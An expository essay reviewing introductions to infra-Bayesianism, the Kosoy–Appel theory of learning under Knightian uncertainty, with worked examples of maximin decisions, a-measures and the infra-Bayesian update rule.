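# Introductions to Infra-Bayesianism: What They Teach and Where They Simplify

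## What infra-Bayesianism is and what an introduction has to convey

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents that cannot describe their world exactly. Each of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses is a complete probability model of the world, whereas each of an infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses is a set of such models, which the agent judges by its worst member. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, introduced the theory in 2020 in a series of forum posts that began with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. It is part of Kosoy's research programme on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. It builds on imprecise probability, an older field that represents beliefs by sets of distributions. The posts are difficult, and Kosoy and Appel warned at the outset that the series stacks new concepts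 on one another like a mathematics textbook and that nobody would get through it in one sitting. Various people, including Kosoy and Appel, have since tried to make the theory easier to learn.

### Agents, environments and priors

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, observes what happens and receives reward. Brittany Gelb's primer, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), uses the example of a bird with three levers. At each step the bird presses a lever (the action) and sees whether seeds drop from a feeder (the observation). A history is the record of actions and observations so far. The environment is a function that takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible observation. In the simplest case, each lever has a fixed chance of releasing seeds. The definition also covers a lever that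 always releases seeds unless the bird pressed it on the previous step, in which case it releases them half the time.

A policy is the bird's complete plan: what it will do, or with what probability, after every possible history. A policy and an environment together give each history a definite probability, so within a given environment each policy has an expected reward. (Gelb counts losses where others count rewards, which turns every "highest" into a "lowest" and changes nothing else.)

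A Bayesian bird that cannot see the machinery starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each environment it considers possible. After each observation, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each environment's probability by the probability that environment assigned to the observation, then rescaling so the total is one. Suppose the bird thinks lever 1 is equally likely to pay out 80 percent of the time or 20 percent. If it presses the lever once and gets seeds, the probability of the 80 percent environment rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The bird then follows the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over environments weighted by their current probabilities.

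### When the true world has prior zero

Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the agent's existing hypotheses, so an environment with prior zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If the true environment has a positive prior, however small, the setting is realizable, and a classical theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that the agent's predictions come to match what happens under the policy it follows. That guarantee does not apply in the non-realizable setting, where the true environment is missing from the agent's hypotheses.

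*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives an example small enough to compute. An agent watches an endless series of coin flips. It assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has some fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely. Its predictions then follow Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after h heads in n flips, the chance of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the real sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. No coin with a fixed bias works this way, so the agent assigns the true world a prior probability of zero.

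After seven flips, five of them heads, the agent uses the formula to assign a probability of 6/9, about 0.67, to another head, but the next eight flips are all tails. After fifteen flips it assigns 11/17, about 0.65, to another tail, and the next sixteen are all heads. More data does not help, because at the end of every run the agent favours another flip of the same kind by roughly two to one, just before the longest run yet of the opposite outcome.

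Some misspecified priors do far less harm. If heads and tails alternate, the same agent converges on a probability of 1/2. This misses the pattern completely, but Gelb notes that it is the best approximation available among biased-coin models. The agent cannot know in advance which of these two cases it is in.

Kosoy and Appel argue that we should expect real agents to be in this position because their computing power is limited. A world that contains the agent, and perhaps other agents more complex than it, takes more computing power to describe than the agent has, so no hypothesis the agent can run will match it.

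A reader commenting on Gelb's post pointed out a gap in this argument. A learner can sometimes identify a rule that it could never compute. Take two candidate rules for labelling networks of points. One returns the size of the largest group in which every point is linked to every other, and the other returns the size of the largest group with no links at all. Both are thought infeasible to compute on large networks. But the learner can tell them apart by asking for the label of a network of n points with every possible link. The answer is n under the first rule and 1 under the second. Someone replied that the example works but that such cases are contrived, because it is extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right for an agent acting in the physical world. It is less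 clear for an agent in a closed, well-specified task, where ordinary Bayesian theory may work perfectly well.

### Hypotheses that are sets

Infra-Bayesianism addresses this problem by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. Kosoy and Appel give the example of an agent that predicts a sequence of bits and learns the property "every other bit is a 0". The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions over bit sequences that have this property. The set contains the true environment even if the remaining bits come from a process far beyond the agent's power to compute. The agent can bet confidently on the bits that the property covers and decline to bet on the rest.

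The agent has Knightian uncertainty (named after the economist Frank Knight) about those remaining bits, meaning that it assigns them no probabilities. The standard way to represent this uncertainty is a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every weighted mixture of its members, and closed if it includes its own boundary. Kosoy (2024) points out in her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, that these requirements lose no generality. A mixture is never worse than its worst component, so adding the mixtures and the boundary doesn't change the worst case.

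The lower expectation of a reward is its smallest expected value across the members of the set. Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the policy whose reward has the highest lower expectation. Writers on infra-Bayesianism often imagine an adversary, Murphy, who looks at the agent's policy and picks the worst member of the set. Kosoy says that Murphy is a mathematical representation of aversion to Knightian uncertainty, and that the agent need not believe anyone is working against it.

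Her thesis illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. Urn I holds 50 red balls and 50 black. Urn II holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. People usually offer less for a bet that pays $100 on a red ball from urn II than for the same bet on urn I, and they do the same for black. No single prior can explain this, because a Bayesian's prices for red and black on the same urn must add up to $100. A credal set can explain it by letting the chance of red from urn II lie anywhere between, say, 0.4 and 0.6. The worst case is a 0.4 chance of red for the bet on red and a 0.6 chance of red for the bet on black, so each bet is worth $100 × 0.4 = $40. Either bet on urn I is worth $50.

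Under maximin, unlike in Bayesian decisions, a random choice can be strictly better than every definite one, a point Kosoy notes in general form. In the urn case, an agent that holds a free ticket and tosses a fair coin to decide between red and black has expected winnings of $50 whatever the urn contains, while choosing either colour outright guarantees expected winnings of only $40.

### The decision rule in full

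The discussion so far covered a single set, but an agent that learns needs many hypotheses, each of them a set, and some way to tell them apart. In a toy example of Kosoy's, a city adjusts its traffic lights every day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a steady but unknown average number of leisure trips. The split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the light settings, in ways that nobody can model. Each possible average is a hypothesis. The agent can put a prior on the average and estimate it from data, but the split remains Knightian within each hypothesis.

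The value of a policy π therefore has two layers:

V(π) = w₁ · L₁(π) + w₂ · L₂(π) + …

Here wᵢ is the prior probability of hypothesis i, and Lᵢ(π) is the lower expectation of reward under hypothesis i when the agent follows π. The agent chooses the policy with the highest V. It averages across hypotheses, as a Bayesian would, and takes the worst case only within each one.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes two easily confused ways of combining sets. The "classical mixture" takes one member from each set and averages these members using the prior weights. Murphy may choose the members but cannot change the weights, so the worst mixture is the mixture of the worst members, which gives the formula above. The "Knightian mixture" takes the union of the sets, without weights, and Murphy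 may pick any member of it.

An example invented for this report shows how much the difference matters. An agent can take a bet that pays 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, or take a sure 0.5. Under hypothesis 1, which has prior weight 0.9, the chance of winning lies somewhere in [0.6, 0.8]. Under hypothesis 2, which has prior weight 0.1, it lies anywhere in [0, 1].

| | The bet | The sure 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
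| Worst case under hypothesis 1 (weight 0.9) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Worst case under hypothesis 2 (weight 0.1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Prior-weighted sum | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| Both hypotheses pooled into one set | 0 | 0.5 |

With the prior, the agent values the bet at 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54 and takes it, but if the two sets are pooled, the worst chance of winning is 0 and the agent refuses. A Bayesian who used the midpoint of each interval would value the bet at 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68, so the infra-Bayesian agent with the prior is more cautious but still takes the bet.

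The bet's value falls gradually as the weight on hypothesis 2 rises. If that weight is w, the bet is worth 0.6 × (1 − w), which stays above 0.5 until w reaches one sixth. The pooled set has no such threshold, because including "anything could happen" at all is enough to rule out the bet. A hypothesis under which every option has the same worst case, however bad, doesn't affect the choice, because it adds the same amount to every option's value.

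A reader who has learned only that an infra-Bayesian agent "assumes the worst" will do the pooled calculation and reasonably conclude that such an agent can hardly do anything. The shorthand is tempting even for people who know the mathematics. The abstract of Aryal and colleagues' paper contrasts worst-case evaluation with "weighted averaging", although the paper itself defines a classical mixture as a weighted average of this kind.

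### Five points to check

Credal sets and maximin were part of imprecise probability long before 2020, so an introduction can explain both correctly and still teach a different theory. Whether it teaches infra-Bayesianism in particular depends on five further points.

1. The prior over sets. The agent has probabilities for its hypotheses and takes the worst case only inside each, as in the 0.54 calculation.

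2. Why sets of distributions are not enough. Once an observation has ruled out some branches of the future, the agent still needs to know how much expected reward each member of the set had on those branches, and a bare probability distribution has nowhere to keep that number. The theory's general belief object, the infradistribution, therefore contains pairs of a measure and a number (a-measures), with credal sets as a special case; *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's 2025 sequence, stays with credal sets for simplicity.

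3. How updating works. Applying Bayes' rule separately to every member of a set can make the agent abandon a plan that was best before the observation, even though the observation was one that the plan had foreseen. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the number from the second point, along with the probability that each member gave to the observation, and so avoids the reversal.

4. How policy-dependent problems are handled. In some problems the environment responds to what the agent would do, as when a predictor fills a box according to a forecast of the agent's choice. The theory replaces such an environment with a set of ordinary ones, each with a different policy written into it, and uses a special reward (the Nirvana trick) to keep Murphy from choosing one that mismatches the agent's behaviour.

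5. What is proved about learning. The theorems limit regret, the reward that an agent loses while it learns, and they measure it against what the agent could have guaranteed had it known the true hypothesis, which may be well short of the best reward available in the actual world. In the traffic example Kosoy proves that the total shortfall over N days grows no faster than roughly the square root of N, so that the average daily shortfall tends to zero, with the best result against worst-case drivers as the benchmark.

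## The authors' own introduction of 2020

The opening post of the sequence began as Appel's plan for a much shorter summary of Kosoy's scattered posts about incomplete models, which are hypotheses that describe only some features of what an agent will observe. Appel and Kosoy, who signed as Diffractor and Vanessa, recount that the summary stopped working once they reached the mathematical details. Kosoy then found a more general structure that contained the old ideas as special cases, and after five months of joint work they had a new theory. Almost all the ideas and theorems came from Kosoy, and Appel wrote the text and fleshed out the proofs.

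The introduction came out in August 2020 with two long technical posts, one on the theory's basic mathematical objects and one on agents that act. The introduction has no theorems. Kosoy and Appel use it to explain why the technical posts need such unfamiliar definitions, starting from the obvious definition and showing where it fails.

### Three requirements

The earlier work on incomplete models covered only prediction. Each hypothesis was a credal set over sequences of observations. Given a fixed list of these sets, the predictor's forecasts converged to every set on the list that contained the true distribution. For an agent that acts, the obvious counterpart is a set of environments and the maximin rule. Kosoy and Appel could not find a good way to update such a set on an observation, so they wrote down three requirements for a replacement.

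Most of the post is motivated by a requirement called dynamic consistency, which concerns pairs of policies that differ only in what they do after some history h. If the agent reaches h and judges one continuation better, it should also prefer the policy with that continuation when it compares the two policies from the start.

Kosoy and Appel also want to treat hypotheses that always behave alike as a single hypothesis. Finally, they want to cover problems in which the environment responds to what the agent would do, and they use the Nirvana trick for this.

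### Heads or tails

The main example in the post uses a fair coin and two environments, COPY and REVERSE HEADS. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

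A policy gives an answer for each side of the coin, so there are four policies. Kosoy and Appel work out the two that say "tails" when the coin shows tails, because that answer helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. The table adds the other two.

| Says on seeing heads | Says on seeing tails | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
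| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Always saying "tails" has the highest guarantee, so the maximin rule selects it.

Now the coin lands heads. Heads had a probability of one half in both environments, so an agent that updates each environment separately remains just as uncertain about which one it is in. Saying "heads" earns a reward of 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent has no reason to prefer one answer, although it had a reason to prefer "tails" before the toss.

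The separate update has lost track of the tails branch. The agent was going to say "tails" there, which contributed 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. These are the off-history values. They no longer depend on anything the agent does, but they differ between the environments, so they affect which environment is the worse one. If the agent keeps them, its sums after seeing heads are:

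| Says now | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |

These are the same numbers as in the top two rows of the first table, so the agent agrees with its earlier self.

The right answer on heads also depends on what the agent would have said on tails. Kosoy and Appel mention, without giving figures, the case where the agent has foolishly committed to saying "heads" when the coin shows tails. Its off-history values are then 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. When the coin shows heads, saying "heads" guarantees 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees 0, so the agent should say "heads". To update properly, an agent therefore needs its reward function and its plan for the branches that did not happen, as well as the observation.

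### How good the example is

With the original numbers, separate updating produces only a tie, and someone could fairly reply that the agent might break it in favour of its old plan. A commenter who was arguing against Kosoy and Appel suggested a small change that makes the conflict harder to avoid, in which saying "heads" on heads in REVERSE HEADS is worth 0.1 instead of 0. Always saying "tails" still guarantees 0.5, and matching the coin now guarantees 0.3. But after heads, separate updating gives "heads" a worst case of 0.1 and "tails" a worst case of 0, so the agent strictly prefers to abandon the better plan.

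The commenter took this as evidence for the agent who has seen the coin, and asked why the earlier self should be the one who is right. A reply in the thread pointed out that the same question arises for Bayesians, since priors are subjective and nothing obviously forces today's beliefs to follow from yesterday's by Bayes' rule. It also gave a practical reason for siding with the earlier self. In theorems about regret, an agent is evaluated from the standpoint of its prior, so a learning algorithm meant to satisfy them should stay consistent with that standpoint. The reply allowed exceptions, such as an agent whose earlier self has grounds to trust its later reasoning more than its own. This is a good reason for someone who designs learning algorithms, but I doubt it would persuade a person who wants to know what to say when the coin shows heads.

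The table also assumes that the agent doesn't randomize. Under maximin, a random choice can beat every definite one, as it did with the free ticket for the urn of unknown contents, and it does here too. Suppose the agent says "tails" on tails, and on heads says "tails" with probability 3/4. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 = 0.625 in COPY and 0.5 × 3/4 + 0.25 = 0.625 in REVERSE HEADS. This guarantees a higher expected reward than any policy in the table.

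Kosoy and Appel consider only deterministic policies, for two reasons. The technical reason is that the Nirvana trick with infinite reward fails for random policies. The other is that a random policy presupposes a source of random bits that nothing else in the world can read or tamper with. An agent that wants to randomise can feed a number into a random number generator in its environment, but that generator may be biased, insecure or missing. The coin example has no generator, so "always say tails" is the best policy available.

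The lesson about updating still holds if we allow randomisation. An agent that keeps the off-history values still chooses the 3/4 mixture after seeing heads, because its sums are the same as before the toss. An agent that updates each environment separately would choose a 50/50 mixture, which guarantees 0.5 on the heads branch. Evaluated before the toss, that policy guarantees only 0.5, compared with 0.625 for the 3/4 mixture.

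### From distributions to a-measures

In the coin example, both environments give the observation the same probability. Kosoy and Appel use a separate illustration for the case where they do not. Two distributions, A and B, are in the agent's set, and A gives the observation a probability of 0.5 while B gives it 0.01. If the agent updates each distribution and then returns to complete uncertainty between them, it ignores the fact that A made the observation fifty times more likely. So the agent should leave the distributions at their reduced size. A becomes a measure with a total of 0.5 and B a measure with a total of 0.01. (A measure assigns non-negative amounts to outcomes, as a probability distribution does, but the amounts need not add up to 1.)

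This would be enough if the agent averaged over A and B, but under the maximin rule it makes matters worse. Any reward between 0 and 1 is worth at most 0.01 under B, so B will nearly always be the worst case, and the agent will plan around the distribution that the evidence counts against.

The off-history values correct this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent expects an average reward of 0.6 on the other branches under both distributions. The off-history value is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for A and 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 for B. If the reward on the observed branch is r, the total value is now 0.3 + 0.5r under A and 0.594 + 0.01r under B. A gives the lower total when r is below 0.6, so in that range A determines what the agent does.

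Each member of the set therefore has to be a pair (m, b), where m is a measure and b is the off-history value, a non-negative number. The value of a reward function f under this pair is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of the rewards weighted by m. Kosoy and Appel call the pair an affine measure, or a-measure, because a linear function plus a constant is an affine function.

### The update rule

The opening post explains the ingredients of the update, and the technical post on basic objects gives the general formula. When an observation definitely rules out some branches, the agent does the following to each pair (m, b) in its set.

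1. It restricts m to the branch that it has observed.
2. It adds to b the expected reward that m gave to the other branches under the agent's plan.
3. It subtracts one number from every b and divides every m and b by another, choosing the two numbers so that a constant reward of 0 again has a lower expectation of 0 and a constant reward of 1 has a lower expectation of 1.

In the coin example, the agent starts with two probability distributions, both with b = 0. After the first two steps, COPY and REVERSE HEADS each have a measure of total 0.5 on the heads branch, but b is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. A constant reward of 0 on the heads branch is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so its lower expectation is 0.25. A constant reward of 1 is worth 1 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its lower expectation is 0.75. The agent subtracts 0.25 from each b and divides by 0.75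 − 0.25 = 0.5.

Each measure again has a total of 1, with b = 0.5 for COPY and b = 0 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 1 + 0 = 1 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5. Saying "heads" is worth 1.5 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0. Before rescaling, the worst cases were 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", so the ranking is the same.

This calculation started with a set containing only probability distributions and produced a set in which one member has an offset of 0.5 and the other has none. A credal set cannot represent that difference. An agent may start with a credal set, but it generally will not have one after its first observation.

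If the set contains a single probability distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule, because the subtraction removes the only off-history value and the agent divides by the probability of the observation. If the set has several members, the agent divides by the gap between the lower expectations of the constant rewards 0 and 1, which need not be a probability that any member assigned. In the invented case of A and B, a constant reward of 0 is worth 0.3 at worst and a constant reward of 1 is worth 0.604 at worst. The gap is 0.304, although A gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and B gave it 0.01. The technical post suggests reading the gap as a measure of how much is at stake on the observed branch.

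An agent with several hypotheses also uses the gap to update its prior. It updates each hypothesis by the rule above, multiplies that hypothesis's prior weight by its gap, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Two hypotheses that start with equal weight and have gaps of 0.5 and 0.1 end up with weights of 5/6 and 1/6. If nothing the agent does after the observation can matter under a hypothesis, that hypothesis has a gap of 0, so its weight becomes 0.

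Kosoy and Appel use this rule to prove dynamic consistency in the technical post on agents. If one continuation is better than another after the update, the policy containing it is also better when judged from the start, and if the two continuations are equally good, so are their policies. They admit that having to know one's entire plan for the other branches is a theoretical standard that real agents do not meet.

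### Signed measures and belief functions

The opening post extends the definitions in two steps so that equivalent hypotheses count as one. Kosoy and Appel first assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, which any bounded reward can satisfy after rescaling. They then allow measures that assign negative amounts to some outcomes, provided that b is at least as large as the total negative amount, so that no permitted reward function can give the pair of measure and b a value below zero. They call such a pair a signed affine measure, or sa-measure.

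The post gives little idea of why negative amounts are useful, but a small example shows it. Suppose a set contains the pair "outcome y for certain, with b = 0", which gives f the value f(y). Adding the pair "no measure at all, with b = 1" produces an equivalent set, because the new pair gives every f the value 1, and f(y) is never higher than 1. To get from the old pair to the new one, we subtract a measure of 1 on y and add 1 to b, and this change is an sa-measure. Kosoy and Appel add every possible sa-measure to every member to obtain the largest set with the same lower expectations, which they use to represent all the sets equivalent to it.

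They later found that the theory did not need the sa-measures that readers had worked to understand in 2020. In a further technical post, they let reward functions take any bounded values, positive or negative, which removed the signed measures from the definition. In the example, if f(y) can be 5, adding the pair that is always worth 1 lowers the worst case, so adding it is no longer harmless.

The other step replaces sets of environments with belief functions. Suppose an agent can take action 0 or 1, and the outcome is also 0 or 1. A set contains two environments, one that always produces outcome 0 and one that always produces outcome 1. In a third, which Kosoy and Appel call a "chameleon environment", the outcome equals the action. An agent that takes action 0 cannot tell the chameleon environment from the one that always produces 0, and likewise for action 1. Adding it to the set therefore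 makes no difference to any policy, even though the set has changed.

A belief function avoids this redundancy. It takes a policy and returns the set of probability distributions over histories that could result from following it. In the example, it returns both outcomes for either action, with or without the chameleon. The full definition uses sets of sa-measures instead of sets of distributions, because updating requires offsets. The technical post on agents mostly works with a-measures, however, because negative amounts cause problems when combined with infinite reward.

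This argument also relies on deterministic policies, more heavily than the coin example does. Suppose the agent gets 1 if its action differs from the outcome and 0 if they match. If it can privately toss a fair coin to choose its action, its expected reward is 0.5 in both constant environments. In the chameleon environment, the action always matches the outcome, so the reward is always 0. Adding that environment to the set therefore lowers the expected reward this agent can guarantee from 0.5 to 0. An agent that chooses deterministically can guarantee only 0 with or without the chameleon environment, which is why Kosoy and Appel can treat the two sets as equivalent.

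### What a beginner could learn from it

The coin example is the best part of the post for a newcomer. In a few lines of arithmetic, it shows that maximin applies to expected rewards, that updating each member of a set separately can undo a good plan, and that adding a single number fixes this. It also explains why the theory needs more than credal sets, which a summary like "Bayesianism with worst-case reasoning" would not.

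The text around the coin example requires much more background. The first page mentions AIXI, Solomonoff induction, halting oracles, VC theory and logical inductors with almost no explanation. These are all established ideas in learning theory or in the theory of idealised agents, but readers don't need any of them to follow the coin example.

The most serious omission is the prior over hypotheses. Every example in the post concerns a single set, and Kosoy and Appel mention mixing hypotheses into a prior only briefly, near the end, when they list what the technical posts will cover. Comments under the post suggest how this misled people. One reader imagined an agent playing slot machines in a world where a meteor might come through the ceiling, and wanted the agent to be able to ignore the meteor. The reply was that the agent could assign 95 percent probability to a hypothesis in which the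 game proceeds normally and 5 percent to one in which anything could happen. The second hypothesis would not affect the agent's choice if its worst case were the same for every action. Another participant objected that some actions, such as tearful goodbyes, would keep their value even with a meteor on the way. The answer was that the agent would say its goodbyes if that meant giving up little in the normal world, and that goodbyes would dominate its behaviour only if its uncertainty about the meteor were entirely Knightian.

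Another commenter worried that the agent would destroy resources so that Murphy could not use them. Someone replied with two hypotheses. Under the first, the world behaves normally. Under the second, things can go worse the more energy is available, so burning energy is a sensible precaution. In a simple case of the reply's calculation, normal behaviour earns 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, while burning energy earns 0.1 under both. The agent then behaves normally as long as the first hypothesis has a weight above 10 percent. The same person urged the commenter to stop reasoning about Murphy as a real opponent and to look at the sets and the equation. That is sound advice, but the post had introduced Murphy as "whatever force is picking the worst-case environment", and it offered no example with a prior to show readers how the equation differs from a real opponent.

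The opening post also leaves learning for later, saying only that such material is coming. The technical post on agents defines a family of hypotheses as learnable if some policy, adjusted to how patient the agent is, has regret that tends to zero under every hypothesis in the family as the agent becomes more patient. It then proves that the best policy for a prior over a learnable family will learn that family. This result justifies describing the theory as one about learning.

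The technical posts add many definitions and proofs but few small examples. One reader who had reached the post on agents asked whether the agent would keep three bell curves for a train's position and update each one after a noisy measurement. The reader also asked for a worked example of an update with a definite prior and observation. The person who replied explained that updating every distribution in the set is not the infra-Bayesian rule, and that an update generally turns a credal set into something that is no longer one, but did not give an example. The coin calculation, which requires only fractions, would have answered the question if continued through the rescaling step.

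### The living textbook

One admirer called the sequence a favourite among the year's work on the foundations of agency and added, "I say this without actually understanding it." In a later comment on the post, Appel still endorsed the research but thought he could now explain much of it from scratch better than the existing posts did. He had kept finding connections that made the ideas simpler. The Nirvana trick, for instance, had looked like a hack that happened to work, but now followed directly from the most elegant version of the mathematics. He was therefore writing a "living textbook" that would build up the theory from the beginning and change as the research advanced.

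Someone putting together a curriculum asked whether a public version existed. Appel offered the textbook's exercises, which a reader could use to reinvent a good part of the theory. He thought people learned and remembered more by working through proofs than by slogging through the old posts. But the exercises contained little motivation, and he had not calibrated their difficulty because few people had worked through all of them. He considered releasing them one at a time for a group to solve together, and said he would look into getting them out sooner.

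The contents page of the sequence *Infra-Bayesianism* lists nine main posts and fifteen posts of proofs, but no textbook. The last main post is "Infra-Exercises, Part 1", and there is no Part 2. The opening post is still listed first, but a notice on it now directs beginners elsewhere.

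## Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped, January 2021

Five months after the sequence began, Adam Shimi published *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021), a guide for readers who had got lost in the sequence. He thought Kosoy and Appel were good at providing intuitions, and blamed the difficulty on the complexity of the theory and on links to earlier research that the posts mention only in passing. His guide tells the reader which numbered definition or theorem in the technical posts goes with which intuition. It then follows one route in detail, from the theory's basic objects to Newcomb's problem (where he mistakenly has the predictor fill a box that it should leave empty). Kosoy and Appel answered his questions and commented on the text.

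He says what he did not follow, so readers know which parts to check elsewhere. He is not sure he understands every proof, he kept having to look up functional analysis (the extension of linear algebra to infinitely many dimensions) on Wikipedia, and he does not know where one of the conditions in the central definition matters.

Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped has become dated, along with the original sequence it explains. Diffractor and Vanessa now warn that the sequence uses obsolete notation, although it contains some results that appear nowhere else.

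### Why anyone would want the theory

adamShimi begins with three assumptions behind Kosoy's research, which he calls cruxes because people who reject them will probably see little point in the rest. The first is that experiments alone cannot show that an AI system is aligned, since a failure might happen at a scale where nobody could notice or correct it. He thinks nearly everyone in the field accepts this. The second is that the missing guarantees must come from a mathematical theory. This is contested: most researchers would welcome such results, but some doubt that they exist.

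The third crux is that the best candidate is a theory of reinforcement learning. "Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped" supports this by noting that many people who doubt the mathematical approach work on deep reinforcement learning. This is weak support, because someone could experiment on such systems believing that no useful theory is possible. That person would agree with Kosoy about the subject matter but still reject the crux.

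He then explains the "ergodicity assumptions" that the opening post had mentioned but not explained. Kosoy and Appel had written there that the best result they could find on Bayesian prediction in the non-realizable setting relies on these assumptions. He says they assume, roughly, that the world eventually settles into a fixed distribution, which will probably happen around the heat death of the universe. The coin with ever-longer runs of heads and tails is a simple world that never settles, because the share of heads keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds.

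He also corrects a misunderstanding he once had, explaining that a setting can be non-realizable even if someone knows the true hypothesis, as long as the agent cannot feasibly compute it.

Two earlier lines of work dealt with this problem for prediction. The first, logical induction, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and guarantees that no trader can exploit its mistakes for unlimited profit. This guarantee can be stated without reference to a true distribution. In the second, Kosoy's work on incomplete models, the predictor has to compute only the sets efficiently, not the true distribution. Neither gives the guarantees about expected reward that an agent needs when it acts.

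adamShimi adds a historical detail. Kosoy and Appel learned about the main books on imprecise probability only after they had finished most of their research. Infra-Bayesianism extends that field mathematically, but it did not start from it.

### Measures as lists of numbers

The technical posts need functional analysis because histories can go on forever, so there may be infinitely many outcomes. The guide simplifies this mainly by considering only histories up to some length n. If the agent has finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many such histories. A measure is then just a list of non-negative numbers, one for each history, and an a-measure is such a list with the offset b appended.

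The value of a reward function f is m(f) + b. Suppose there are two histories, the measure m is (0.3, 0.2) and b is 0.1. If the rewards are 1 and 0.5, the value is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. This is the dot product of (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (1, 0.5, 1). The lower expectation is the smallest such product over all members of the set.

Very little of the definition is lost this way, but the learning theorems describe an agent that looks further and further ahead, which no fixed cut-off can express.

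With a single outcome, the whole theory fits on a flat graph. The reward function is one number f between 0 and 1, and the pair (m, b) is a straight line whose height at f is mf + b. An a-measure is a line that starts at or above zero and does not slope downwards. An sa-measure may slope downwards, provided it stays at or above zero all the way from f = 0 to f = 1. (The guide misstates this definition by placing sa-measures among lists of non-negative numbers, where there would be no negative amounts to limit.)

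The guide has a plot of this kind but no worked numbers, so the numbers here are invented. The a-measures (2, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) give the lines 2f and (f + 1)/2, and the lower expectation h(f) is the height of whichever line is lower at f.

| Reward f | 2f | (f + 1)/2 | h(f) | Any set of probability distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
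| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column has only one possible set of values, because a single outcome has only one probability distribution, which gives that outcome probability 1. Every set of distributions therefore gives h(f) = f.

An ordinary update can produce a measure of 2, even though the measure began as a probability. Suppose the observation had a probability of 0.8 under distribution A, and the agent expected no reward on the other branches. Under distribution B, the observation had a probability of 0.2, and the agent expected an average reward of 0.25 on the other branches, so the off-history value is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Before rescaling, the pairs are (0.8, 0) and (0.2, 0.2). In the worst case, a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 0.4, so the agent divides everything by 0.4 and gets (2, 0) and (1/2, 1/2).

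This also explains what h(1/3) = 2/3 means. The agent can guarantee a total of 0 if it gets nothing on the observed branch, and 0.4 if it gets the maximum there. A reward of 1/3 on that branch raises the guaranteed total two thirds of the way from 0 to 0.4.

Replacing the infradistribution with a set of distributions can change what the agent does. Suppose there are now two outcomes, x and y, and two equally weighted hypotheses. Under the first, the pair of a-measures above applies to x. Under the second, y is certain. The agent can choose an action that yields 1/3 on x and nothing on y, or one that yields nothing on x and 1/2 on y. The first action is worth 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and the second 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the agent takes the first. If we replace the first hypothesis with "x is certain", the first action is worth only 1/6 and the agent takes the second.

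When adamShimi introduces the maximin rule, he describes an infradistribution as a set of probability distributions and adds that the difference from sa-measures is "not important here". He is right for that purpose, since Murphy picks the worst member of the set whatever its members are. A few paragraphs later he explains why the theory needs the scaling and the offset, and his conclusion more accurately describes infradistributions as sets of distributions with additional data. But a reader may remember the shorter description. The entry *Infra-Bayesianism* on nLab, a mathematics wiki, distinguishes three levels of generality, with infradistributions generalising credal sets, which generalise probability distributions. For example, with only one possible outcome, there is one distribution and one credal set but infinitely many infradistributions.

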